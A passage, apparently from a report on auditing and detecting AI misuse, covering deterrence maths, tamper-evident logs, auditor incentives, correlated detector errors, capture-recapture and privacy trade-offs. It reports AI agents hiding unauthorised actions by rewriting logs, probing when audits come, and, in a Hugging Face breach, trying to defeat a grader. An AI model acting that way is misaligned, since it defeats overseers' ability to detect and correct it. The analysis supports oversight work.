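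(1 − p) × G − p × R

The act stops being worthwhile when this is zero or less, which gives the condition:

p ≥ G ÷ (G + R)

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates the penalty needed to deter a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must be at least nine times the gain, and at 5% it must be 19 times the gain.

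*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies an equivalent condition to companies that train models for customers. In its example, an auditor checks 10 of 200 records. To deter a single violation, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. With five violations, it must exceed only 3.38 times the total gain, and with ten, 1.45 times, because the auditor is more likely to find at least one. The experiments tested detection, not deterrence, and the condition assumes that someone can enforce the penalty.

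That assumption often fails for misuse of commercial models. If a banned account costs $20 to replace and the misuse earns $180 (invented figures), the provider would have to detect 90% of such misuse to deter it. The proxy networks that Anthropic described routinely replaced banned accounts, so a ban was little deterrent. Rarer audits might be enough to deter an employee who could lose a job.

Raising the penalty takes fewer resources than auditing more often, but it has a drawback that the condition leaves out. In the model of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), behaviour depends only on the product of the penalty and the chance of detection, yet combinations with the same product are not equally good for society. One reason for caution is that investigators sometimes accuse innocent people, and a mistaken dismissal may do far more harm than a mistaken warning.

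### When the audited party can hide evidence

The simple condition treats the chance of detection as fixed. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) let the audited party reduce that chance. They model an AI agent that chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and how much to hide the unauthorised one, for example by rewriting a command history or using a part of the system with less logging. The agent's developer chooses how often to audit and how severely to penalise violations.

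Their deterrence threshold is the largest net gain from a violation per unit of detection probability that survives hiding, divided by the penalty. In symbols, let k be the cost of hiding and q the chance that an audit finds what is left. Let S be everything the violator loses by being caught, including the gain. Audits with probability a deter the violation if, for every available way of hiding it:

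a ≥ (G − k) ÷ (q × S)

Gans and Holden note that the mechanisms also apply to people. Suppose a clerk at the insurance company can gain 10 by selling customer data and would lose 200 if caught. The table gives the expected payoff at four audit rates.

| How the clerk hides the sale (invented figures) | Cost of hiding | Chance an audit finds it | 2% audits | 6% audits | 8% audits | 12% audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
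| Not at all | 0 | 100% | 6 | −2 | −6 | −14 |
| Partly | 4 | 40% | 4.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −3.6 |
| Thoroughly | 9 | 5% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

At an audit rate of 2%, the clerk does best by selling the data openly. At 6%, the clerk does best by partly hiding the sale, and at 8%, by hiding it thoroughly. At 12%, selling the data is not worthwhile even if hidden, so the clerk obeys the rule.

More auditing doesn't always raise the chance of catching the clerk. The chance is 2.4% when the company audits 6% of staff (6% × 40%), but 0.4% when it audits 8% (8% × 5%). The paper's first main result is that more auditing deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide more, so the share of them that auditors catch can fall. As Market Business News points out in its account of the paper, a falling detection rate among these violators doesn't necessarily mean the problem has gone away.

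Audits can be rare and still deter every type of agent under three conditions:

1. Evidence of the violation survives attempts to hide it.
2. The agent can't learn whether it will face an audit before it acts.
3. The penalty can be as large as deterrence requires, instead of stopping at the loss of the reward.

In the clerk's case, raising the penalty from 200 to 2,000 would reduce the necessary audit rate from 10% to 1%. But if the clerk could spend 9 to erase the evidence completely, selling the data would always leave a profit of 1, no matter how large the penalty or how frequent the audits. The company would then have to make erasure more expensive, protect the evidence, or reduce the gain from the sale.

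A simple calculation shows why selection must be unpredictable. Suppose the clerk can pay r to find out whether an audit is coming, and sells the data only if it isn't. If a is the probability of an audit and G is the gain from selling, the clerk's expected payoff is (1 − a) × G − r, which doesn't include the penalty. With a gain of 10 and a cost of 1, the company would have to audit at least 90% of the time to deter the clerk. Gans and Holden prove a more general version and conclude that rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to someone who first tries to find out whether an audit is coming.

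Large penalties are also easier to set for an AI agent than for a person. A clerk has limited wealth and can refuse a job that carries ruinous fines, while a developer sets an agent's penalties in its training objective. Yet Gans and Holden concede that a penalty in the objective may not change what the agent prefers, and that hiding may be no burden to the agent if it uses the developer's resources.

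They apply the model to the Hugging Face breach, in which agents broke the rules without a human misuser. Most of the tasks discussed on the message board had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that stopped would get no credit, and the worst penalty they expected was disqualification, which would lose them only the credit for the task. An unauthorised attempt was therefore never worse for them than giving up. Many agents also expected a check on how they had found their answers and tried to learn how it worked so that they could defeat it, but OpenAI's grader made no such check.

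On this reading, the penalty was inadequate and the grader was too predictable, while the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it. The explanation fits the known facts, but Gans and Holden proposed it after the event, and one case can't test a general theory. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed. Its most practical suggestion is probably to give agents some credit for stopping when they can't finish a task legitimately, which reduces the net gain from a violation without extra auditing.

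### Logs that the audited party can't rewrite

The first of the three conditions depends mainly on where a company keeps its records. An append-only log lets ordinary users add entries but not change or delete them. An administrator who controls the storage may still be able to replace the whole file, so someone outside the administrator's control should hold a copy.

At the insurance company, this could work as follows:

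1. The gateway writes each entry, because the employee or agent under observation shouldn't write its own record. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes this rule for AI agents.
2. The log links the entries by their fingerprints in a hash chain.
3. Every minute, the gateway sends the newest entries and their fingerprint to an outside auditor's server, which the insurer's staff can't alter.
4. During an audit, the auditor recalculates the fingerprints in the insurer's log and compares them with the stored ones.

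An administrator who deletes last month's entries would now leave a mismatch, and the auditor would still have the originals. If the gateway sent only the fingerprints, the auditor would hold far less private data and could still prove that someone had changed the log, but couldn't recover the missing text. Either way, someone could still alter entries made since the last transfer, so transfers should be frequent.

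*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* acknowledges that detecting omitted records still requires outside evidence. The flow log or the provider's bill could supply it.

The same paper deals with a company that tries to influence which records an auditor selects. The company commits to its list of records by sealing it with fingerprints before a random draw selects some of them. The auditor can repeat the calculation to check the selection. If the company can't produce a selected record, the auditor treats the audit as failed, because otherwise the company would be better off losing an awkward record than showing it.

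The company must also be unable to repeat the draw in secret until it likes the result. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of exposing a false record, and the company can secretly make five draws and choose which one to report. It then gets caught only if all five expose the record. The probability of that is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

*Who Can Say No?* also suggests that every AI agent have a named owner, a one-line statement of its purpose, only the permissions that this purpose requires, and an expiry date. Gateways normally don't record this information. An auditor could use it to compare the agent's activity with its stated purpose, though an owner with a forbidden purpose would presumably state an innocent one.

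### What the law lets an auditor see

AI safety laws mostly concern risk assessments and models, not customers' usage records. According to Help Net Security, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and report catastrophic risk from their internal use of those models, with quarterly summaries. A developer can meet this duty with a written assessment, which gives outsiders the company's conclusions but not the logs behind them. The duty doesn't extend to customers' use of the models, such as writing scam letters.

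The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more access. Under Article 91, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information needed to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate risks on a European scale, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

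Neither article specifically mentions users' conversations. The Commission might request usage records as further information, but it would have to explain why it needed them to judge the provider's compliance. Such a justification seems plausible in an investigation into a provider's safeguards against a major cyberattack, but less so in one about everyday fraud.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could read usage records to check whether the controls work, or just confirm that a suitable policy exists. Because the accord isn't legally enforceable, each company can largely decide which the auditor does.

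### Who pays the auditor, and who lets them in?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, proposes making outside audits routine by licensing the auditors, as Scholl describes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set safety standards and license independent organisations to check whether AI developers meet them. Developers could choose to take part, and those that passed would gain some protection from liability. An auditor that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would keep technical findings separate from political decisions.

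Licensed auditors would have an advantage in detecting misuse because they would see more than one company. An auditor who had found a gap in one provider's monitoring could look for the same gap at another, though confidentiality terms might limit what the auditor could tell the second provider.

Scholl objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to assess packages of loans. If an agency's employee refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The government certified the agencies too, but that didn't prevent ratings that were out of line with the real risks.

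Assigning auditors at random would keep strict ones from losing business to lenient ones. Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that the proposal relies on to improve methods of measuring safety. That loss may be smaller for audits of usage records, because an honest auditor could already find a lot with existing methods, such as comparing two logs or reading a random sample.

Penalties for bad audits may also be too small. Scholl cites a $745,000 fine paid by one of the accounting firms that worked for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange. If such a firm earned $5 million from a client (an invented figure) and risked only losing that fee and paying the same fine, the deterrence condition would require an 87% chance of exposure. A ruined reputation can be a far greater penalty, and Arthur Andersen's customers abandoned it after Enron collapsed. But Scholl notes that governments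 have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

Customers may not demand strict audits either. Scholl contrasts AI with buildings, whose buyers want strong fire codes because they don't want to lose what they paid for. Some AI buyers might expect a lightly audited product to get in their way less. Demand for audits depends on who the misuse harms. An insurer has good reason to want a thorough check for leaks of its own customer data, but the victims of scam letters don't choose the scammer's AI provider.

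Evaluators who take no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill, because a company they offend may not give them access again. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of several AI companies, METR disclosed that it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could withdraw silently at any time and that it had set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions.

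METR stood by its conclusions and considered the exercise an excellent step forward, but it called for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and the public. Such standards could require companies to announce when they withdraw and to let evaluators report whether a redaction affected their conclusions. This would not stop a company from refusing to take part, but it would make the refusal public.

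According to The Straits Times, companies worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, which is a reasonable concern. OpenAI's pilot addressed this with company devices and escorts, which seem a small restriction in return for access to internal code. But an escort may learn which systems the evaluators plan to examine next. If the people responsible for those systems find out in time to prepare, the audit is no longer unpredictable.

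## How much does a second observation point add?

A second source of evidence can help a company confirm or dismiss the alarms it already has, and it can reveal misuse that the first source never recorded. Both benefits shrink if the two sources contain the same errors.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to misusers. Its classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. (All the figures about this provider are invented.) The classifier flags 80 misusers and about 1,000 innocent users, so only about 7% of its alarms are correct.

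This is the base-rate problem, which Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out for software that looks for break-ins. If b is the share of cases that are misuse, r the recall and f the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million audit records a day and has two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves ten records, so only 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. Even with perfect recall, a detector would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. If recall fell to 70%, precision would drop only to 58%. If recall stayed perfect but the false positive rate rose to one in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%.

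Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful such a detector can be. He expected a security officer to quickly learn to ignore a system whose alarms were usually false. He assumed his input figures, but the same arithmetic applies to detecting any rare event.

Tests of AI monitors often allow far more false alarms than that. At the 10% limit that Pramod and colleagues used, the provider would flag about 100,000 innocent accounts.

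### Requiring agreement or accepting either alarm

Suppose the provider adds a history check, which reads an account's past requests. The check has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are independent of the classifier's. The provider could require both detectors to raise an alarm before it acts, or it could act when either one does.

| Rule | Misusers flagged (of 100) | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
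|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 80 | About 1,000 | 7% |
| History check alone | 70 | About 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Both must agree | 56 | About 10 | 85% |
| Either is enough | 94 | About 11,000 | 0.8% |

Recall is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% if both must agree, and 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94% if either is enough.

A detector with a precision of 0.7% can raise the precision of another from 7% to 85%, which is easier to follow in terms of odds. Before any alarm, the odds that an account belongs to a misuser are about 1 to 10,000. An alarm multiplies those odds by the detector's recall divided by its false positive rate, which is 800 for the classifier and 70 for the history check. The classifier's alarm brings the odds to 0.08 to 1, and the history check's alarm then brings them to 5.6 to 1. The history check is therefore very useful on the 1,080 accounts the classifier has already flagged, even though it is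 nearly useless on the full million.

Accepting either alarm finds 14 more misusers than the classifier alone, but it also raises about 10,000 more false alarms, or over 700 for each extra misuser. Few investigation teams could handle that many. The number of false alarms depends mostly on the weaker detector, the history check. If its false positive rate were 0.1%, like the classifier's, accepting either alarm would flag only about 2,000 innocent users.

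The right rule depends on what happens after an alarm. A provider that closes accounts automatically should probably require agreement between the two observation points, even though it would then miss 24 of the misusers that the classifier found. If a single missed case could be catastrophic, thousands of false alarms may be acceptable.

Requiring agreement also reduces computation, because the provider has to run the history check only on accounts the classifier flagged. OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents is similar.

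### Coverage matters more than accuracy

So far, both detectors could examine every misuser. Now suppose that 50 of the 100 misusers never cross the boundary where the detectors are placed, and that a network monitor catches 30% of those 50.

| Detectors in use (either alarm is enough) | Found at the boundary (of 50) | Found among bypassers (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 40 | 0 | 40 |
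| Classifier and history check | 47 | 0 | 47 |
| Classifier and network monitor | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| All three | 47 | 15 | 62 |

The two detectors at the boundary find at most 47% of the misuse, and even a perfect detector there would find only 50%. The network monitor has by far the lowest recall of the three detectors, but it adds 15 misusers to the classifier's total, compared with seven for the history check.

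Which addition is better depends on how much misuse bypasses the boundary. The history check catches another 14% of the misuse that crosses the boundary (70% of the 20% that the classifier missed), and the network monitor catches 30% of the misuse that bypasses it. On recall alone, the network monitor is the better addition if more than about 32% of misuse bypasses the boundary. Surveys of unapproved AI use suggest that bypass is common at work, but they don't measure the share of misuse that bypasses the boundary.

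The comparison is complicated by the network monitor's precision, which depends on what the company is looking for. If the company forbids all AI use outside its gateway, every bypass breaks the rules and the monitor's alarms are mostly correct. If it is looking for people who steal customer data, most of the alarms will concern staff who are doing their jobs.

### What happens when detectors fail together

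The combined figures above assume that the detectors' errors are independent. Real detectors may read the same records, rely on the same model or miss misuse disguised in the same way. If the history check caught only misusers the classifier had already caught, the "either" rule would find 80 misusers, not 94.

False alarms are even more sensitive to overlap. The classifier flags about 1,000 innocent users, and an independent history check would flag 1% of them, or 10. But some of those users could, for example, be fraud investigators who paste scam letters into a chatbot, which would look suspicious to both detectors. If the history check flagged 17% of the group, 170 false alarms would remain, and precision under the "both" rule would fall from 85% to about 25%. The correlation between the two detectors' false alarms would still be only about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1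 means perfect agreement, so a company could easily overlook it.

Most measurements of overlap come from language models that judge other models' answers, not from misuse monitors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair was better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, two of these models would both be wrong on about 0.6% of the answer pairs. They were both wrong on roughly 5%, or 7.7 times as often. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56. If misses by the classifier and the history check had the same correlation, the "either" rule would find about 84 of the 100 misusers.

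Using models from different companies didn't help much. Across six leading models, errors correlated about as strongly between providers (0.42) as among Google's three Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate. The three-model panel got 93.3% of the pairs right by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11.

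Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as an effective number of independent judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine models from seven families judged the logical relation between two sentences in 1,000 cases, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong in 51 cases, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

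The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

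Evidence from security work is more encouraging. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search security logs for traces of attacks and found that a majority of them rarely raised the same false alarm, which supports requiring agreement. The comparison with models that judge between two answers is a little generous, though, because judges that are both wrong must pick the same answer, while models searching a log can wrongly pick out different harmless items. The study also left out missed attacks, so it doesn't show whether the models tended to miss the same ones. The same model made mostly different errors when it received the same events in a different format, which is useful for anyone who has only one good model.

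In Azarafrooz's test, seven of the 26 reworded attacks escaped both the per-session judge and the full-log reader, compared with six expected if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is roughly 0.15, but with so few attacks the true value could be zero or as high as 0.5.

Detectors can also share a blind spot because they look for the same thing. For example, three of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested did little better than guessing at detecting prompt injection. Their instructions differed, but all three judged the content of the conversation. Combining them would add almost nothing, while adding a monitor of the agent's actions would help a lot.

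A company can test for overlap before it relies on a combination:

1. Collect cases with known answers, including planted misuse and accounts that a person has confirmed as innocent.
2. Run both detectors on the planted misuse and count the cases that both miss. With 200 cases and miss rates of 20% and 30%, independence predicts 200 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 12. A count of 30 would mean that the detectors share a weakness.
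3. Check whether chance could explain the excess. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among cases of similar difficulty 10,000 times, which removed any other link between judges. None of the shuffled sets reached the real correlation.
4. Take innocent accounts that the classifier flagged and see how many the history check also flags. In a group of 200, independence predicts two, and the 17% in the earlier example would give 34. A random sample of all innocent accounts would have to be enormous to show the same difference.

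A test that uses planted misuse covers only the tactics its testers thought of. If neither detector can recognise a tactic and nobody plants it, the test will understate the overlap in what the two detectors miss.

### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Two sources can also help estimate how much misuse both missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch some animals, tag and release them, then catch a second group and count the tags. If a fifth of the tagged animals turn up again, the second catch probably contains about a fifth of the whole population.

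Suppose the insurance company's gateway review identifies 60 employees who misused AI, the security software on laptops identifies 40, and 12 people are on both lists (invented figures). The software found 12 of the gateway's 60, or 20%. If it found 20% of all misusers, its 40 cases imply a total of 200:

estimated total = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The company knows about 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 people, so an estimated 112 remain undetected. The estimated recall is 30% for the gateway review, 20% for the laptop software and 44% for the two together.

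The estimate is rough because only 12 people are on both lists. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of disease reports, uses Chapman's version, which corrects for small samples. It adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives about 191 here, with a 95% interval from 118 to 265.

The method assumes that the sources are independent, and a link between them biases the estimate. If the company inspects the laptop of everyone the gateway flags, more people will appear on both lists. With 24 shared names instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 100, although the number of misusers hadn't changed. If employees who bypass the gateway rarely use it for anything forbidden, the gateway review and the laptop software would find mostly different people. With six shared names, the estimate would rise to 400. A gateway and a bypass detector are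 therefore a poor pair for this method unless many misusers use both routes.

Matching errors have a similar effect. If the company does not recognise that a gateway key and a laptop belong to the same person, it undercounts the shared names and overestimates the total.

In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) tested five methods of estimating the total number of disease cases from three surveillance systems. They simulated sets of 5,000 cases under eight scenarios. In some, the systems referred patients to each other or some patients were easier to find. All five methods were biased in at least one scenario. In the most complex scenario, methods that allowed for links between the systems came within 20% to 30% of the true total. Earlier reviewers had called the use of capture–recapture in epidemiology an "act of faith", but Braeye and colleagues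 still recommend it, provided researchers first investigate how their sources depend on each other.

With only two lists, the counts can't show whether the sources depend on each other, so *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three. Another remedy is to merge sources that are clearly dependent, as *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* did with two official sources of death records before comparing them with church records. A company should likewise treat two classifiers that read the same gateway log as one source.

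The estimate covers only detectable misuse, because no statistical correction can recover people whom neither source could ever find. The basic method assumes that everyone has the same chance of detection, according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*. Suppose another 300 employees misuse AI only on private phones. The two lists would still contain 60 and 40 names, with 12 on both, and the estimate would still be 200, although the real total would be 500. The estimate would also miss people whose requests look exactly like innocent ones in both records.

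An audit can at least solve the independence problem. Suppose the insurer has 2,000 employees and an auditor examines a random 400 of them, without regard to the gateway's list. The auditor finds 40 misusers, 12 of whom the gateway had already identified. These are the same counts as before, but the random draw now guarantees independence. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that the other source then doesn't have to be representative at all.

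The auditor can count the gateway's 60 cases directly and scale up only the 28 new ones, which gives 60 + 28 × 5 = 200. This is slightly more precise than multiplying 40 by five.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out the conditions for this design in disease testing. The random selection and the other source must not influence each other, researchers must link the results to individuals, almost everyone selected must take part, and the test must be accurate. Accuracy is the hardest condition to meet for AI misuse. An auditor who examines an employee's company records would miss misuse on a private phone and count that employee as innocent.

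### How many records should an auditor read?

A smaller sample is enough if the auditor only wants to know whether violations occur at all. If a share p of the records contains a violation, the chance that n randomly chosen records include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that figure must be no more than 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3 ÷ p. The last column of the table is for an auditor who recognises only 70% of the violations they examine, an invented rate.

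| Share of records with a violation | Records to read if the auditor recognises every violation | Records to read if the auditor recognises 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 |

The last row corresponds to the provider with 100 misusers in a million accounts. A person could read 59 records in a day, but reviewing nearly 30,000 accounts would require a large team or an AI reader, which would make errors of its own.

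Finding no violations in a sample of 59 is weak reassurance, because a log of a million records could still contain nearly 50,000.

The formula also assumes that the auditor draws records independently and that violations aren't clustered. An employee who misuses AI may send 50 bad requests one week and none the next, so an auditor who reads one week's log could miss all of them. Drawing people at random and reading everything each of them sent usually works better. The sample size is then the number of people drawn, and p is the share of people with a violation.

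A second observation point can make an audit much smaller. As an invented example, suppose violations occur in 0.1% of all the insurer's laptop records, but in 5% of records from laptops whose network traffic exceeds what the gateway logged. An auditor who starts with those laptops needs 59 records instead of 2,995 for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The auditor learns little about the other laptops this way, so should also draw some of their records at random.

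All of these sample sizes apply only to violations that left a record in the log the auditor reads.

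## What does wider monitoring cost in privacy, and how can that be reduced?

Every method that finds dispersed misuse also collects more data about people who have done nothing wrong. The provider in the earlier example had a million accounts and 100 misusers. If it stores everyone's conversations to find them, it stores those of 9,999 innocent people for each misuser. Some of these people will have asked about an illness, a divorce or a dispute with their employer.

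The methods differ in what they collect and who holds it. The table is deduced from how each one works.

| Method | What it collects | Who holds it | What it can reveal about innocent people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow log | Device, destination, time, volume | The employer | Which services they use and when, and occasionally a topic |
| Decrypted traffic | The text of whatever passes through the proxy | The employer | Private messages as well as AI use |
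| Stored conversations | Prompts and answers | The provider, a cloud company or the customer | Health, finances, opinions, other people's secrets |
| Links between accounts | Payments, addresses, software details | The provider | That one person owns two accounts they kept apart on purpose |
| Audit sample | Any of the above, for selected people | The auditor as well as the company | The same, to one more party |

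Metadata is usually less sensitive than text, but not always. A record that someone connects to a mental-health chatbot every night reveals a lot about them, even without the text of their conversations.

### Zero-retention contracts and the most capable models

A zero-data-retention contract requires a provider to discard a business customer's prompts and answers once it has processed them. The provider can still run a classifier on each request as it passes, but can't compare it with last week's requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

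Anthropic now requires retention for its most capable models, which it calls covered models. Since 9 June 2026 it has stored their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, on every platform that offers them. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page listed three versions each of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Customers with zero-retention contracts can still use other Claude models on their old terms. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

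Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping data on the grounds that some misuse is visible only across many requests, which is also the premise of Magnet and similar detectors. Its examples are jailbreaks that try hundreds of variations of a prompt, and espionage and extortion campaigns. Another reason, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is that stolen credentials are hard to spot without a record of normal behaviour.

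Many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to test the model because that would have exposed its private test questions. Anthropic then announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for internal applications.

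OpenAI has no such general requirement. It normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and approved customers can have their content excluded. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across a customer's requests and sends OpenAI only a limited signal. But in its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice.

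| Arrangement | Where the text stays | Who can read flagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for covered models | With Anthropic or the cloud platform, for at least 30 days | A small group of approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if the customer chooses | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | The customer's staff; OpenAI learns the category and severity |
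| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted, on OpenAI's systems | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention, for severe risks | With OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the text | OpenAI's reviewers |

All of OpenAI's promises have one exception. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says the law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it stores flagged images for manual review regardless of the contract.

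Keeping the text in the customer's cloud protects it from the provider's employees, but the provider's software still has to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes this distinction and adds that, as of August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes technical guarantees to replace some of the customer's trust in the provider. One is remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a machine is running. A customer could then confirm that the program reading its text is the one it approved. Tetali lists software updates as an unsolved problem, and it seems a serious one here because a provider has to change its detectors often to keep up with attackers.

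These designs suit some kinds of misuse much better than others. If a thief uses the insurance company's key, or a clerk asks for something forbidden, the insurer's security team has good reason to follow up an alert. If the customer is the misuser, like the proxy networks that resold Claude, an alert sent to the customer only warns it. OpenAI would at least learn from its category and severity label that something was wrong. A task split between two customers would also be harder to find, because the text of each half is in a different company's cloud.

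False alarms may also reduce privacy. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* found little detail about how OpenAI would handle them, beyond letting customers share information when they appeal. A wrongly flagged customer may therefore have to clear itself by showing OpenAI the text that the system was designed to keep from the company.

Keeping conversations for 30 days is a compromise. If an attacker splits a task into 30 parts and sends one every three days, a 30-day window never contains more than ten of them. A provider could instead keep a small derived record for longer, such as Magnet's row of ones and zeros, and delete the conversations behind it. That stores far less about each person, but an investigator could no longer check whether the ones in the record were correct.

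### What Clio shows and what it hides

Some questions about misuse don't require anyone to read an individual's conversations. A provider may only want to know what kinds of misuse are common or growing. Anthropic built Clio for this sort of analysis, and described it in *Clio* (2024). It works in five stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarises features of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
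2. **Cluster.** The system groups conversations whose summaries have similar embeddings, and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
3. **Summarise.** A model writes a description of each remaining group.
4. **Audit.** Another model scores each description from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details), so that the system can remove descriptions that reveal too much.
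5. **Browse.** The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, and analysts explore the descriptions instead of the conversations.

*Clio* acknowledges that private details might survive several stages, especially if the stages fail together. The phrase "the only vet on the island", for example, contains no name, so if one model misses it, the others may well miss it too. The paper also mentions group privacy, since a summary can expose a community without identifying any member of it, though Anthropic's own tests suggested that this was unlikely.

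Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, try to extract private information from Clio's output. A minimum group size, such as their example of 50 conversations, protects people only if the conversations in a group come from different people. Somebody who writes 49 fake conversations about a rare illness could have them grouped with one real patient's conversation, and the group's description might then include what the patient wrote. Requiring a minimum number of users makes this harder, but not for someone with thousands of fraudulent accounts. A provider can test for leaks by planting unique invented details in conversations and searching the summaries for them. *CanaryBench* (2026) is a stress test for leaks in summaries of this kind.

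For a misuse investigator, Clio's minimum group size is also its main drawback. If a gang holds 30 conversations about scam letters and Clio groups them separately, it discards the group. If Clio puts them in a group of 5,000 conversations about business correspondence, they make up 0.6% of it, and the description will probably not mention scams. The output also contains no names, order of events or links to accounts, so a provider can learn from it that scam letters are becoming common but must go back to the underlying records to find out who is writing them.

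### Formal guarantees protect misusers too

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) calls Clio's safeguards heuristic, meaning that they may work well but nobody has proved a limit on what they leak. Differential privacy supplies such a limit. Take any two sets of records, D₀ and D₁, that differ only in what one person wrote. An analysis M satisfies the definition if, for every set F of possible outputs:

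P(M(D₁) is in F) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D₀) is in F)

The smaller ε is, the less the output can depend on any one person. (Many systems also allow a tiny probability of exceeding the limit.)

A standard way to achieve differential privacy is to add random noise to each published count, in proportion to the largest change one person could cause. With ε = 1 and each person counted once, noise drawn from a Laplace distribution exceeds 3 in either direction 5% of the time. Noise of that size barely affects a count of 5,000 but can hide a count of one. If each person can contribute 20 conversations to the count, the noise must be 20 times as large, so the level it exceeds 5% of the time rises from 3 to 60.

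*Urania* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first differentially private pipeline for summarising conversations, which describes each group of conversations by keywords that many conversations share instead of letting a model write freely from the text. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* takes a similar precaution by calculating and protecting the numbers first. The language model then only puts the protected result into words, so it receives no private text that it could leak. *CALLIOPE* (2026) aims to produce private insights without embeddings.

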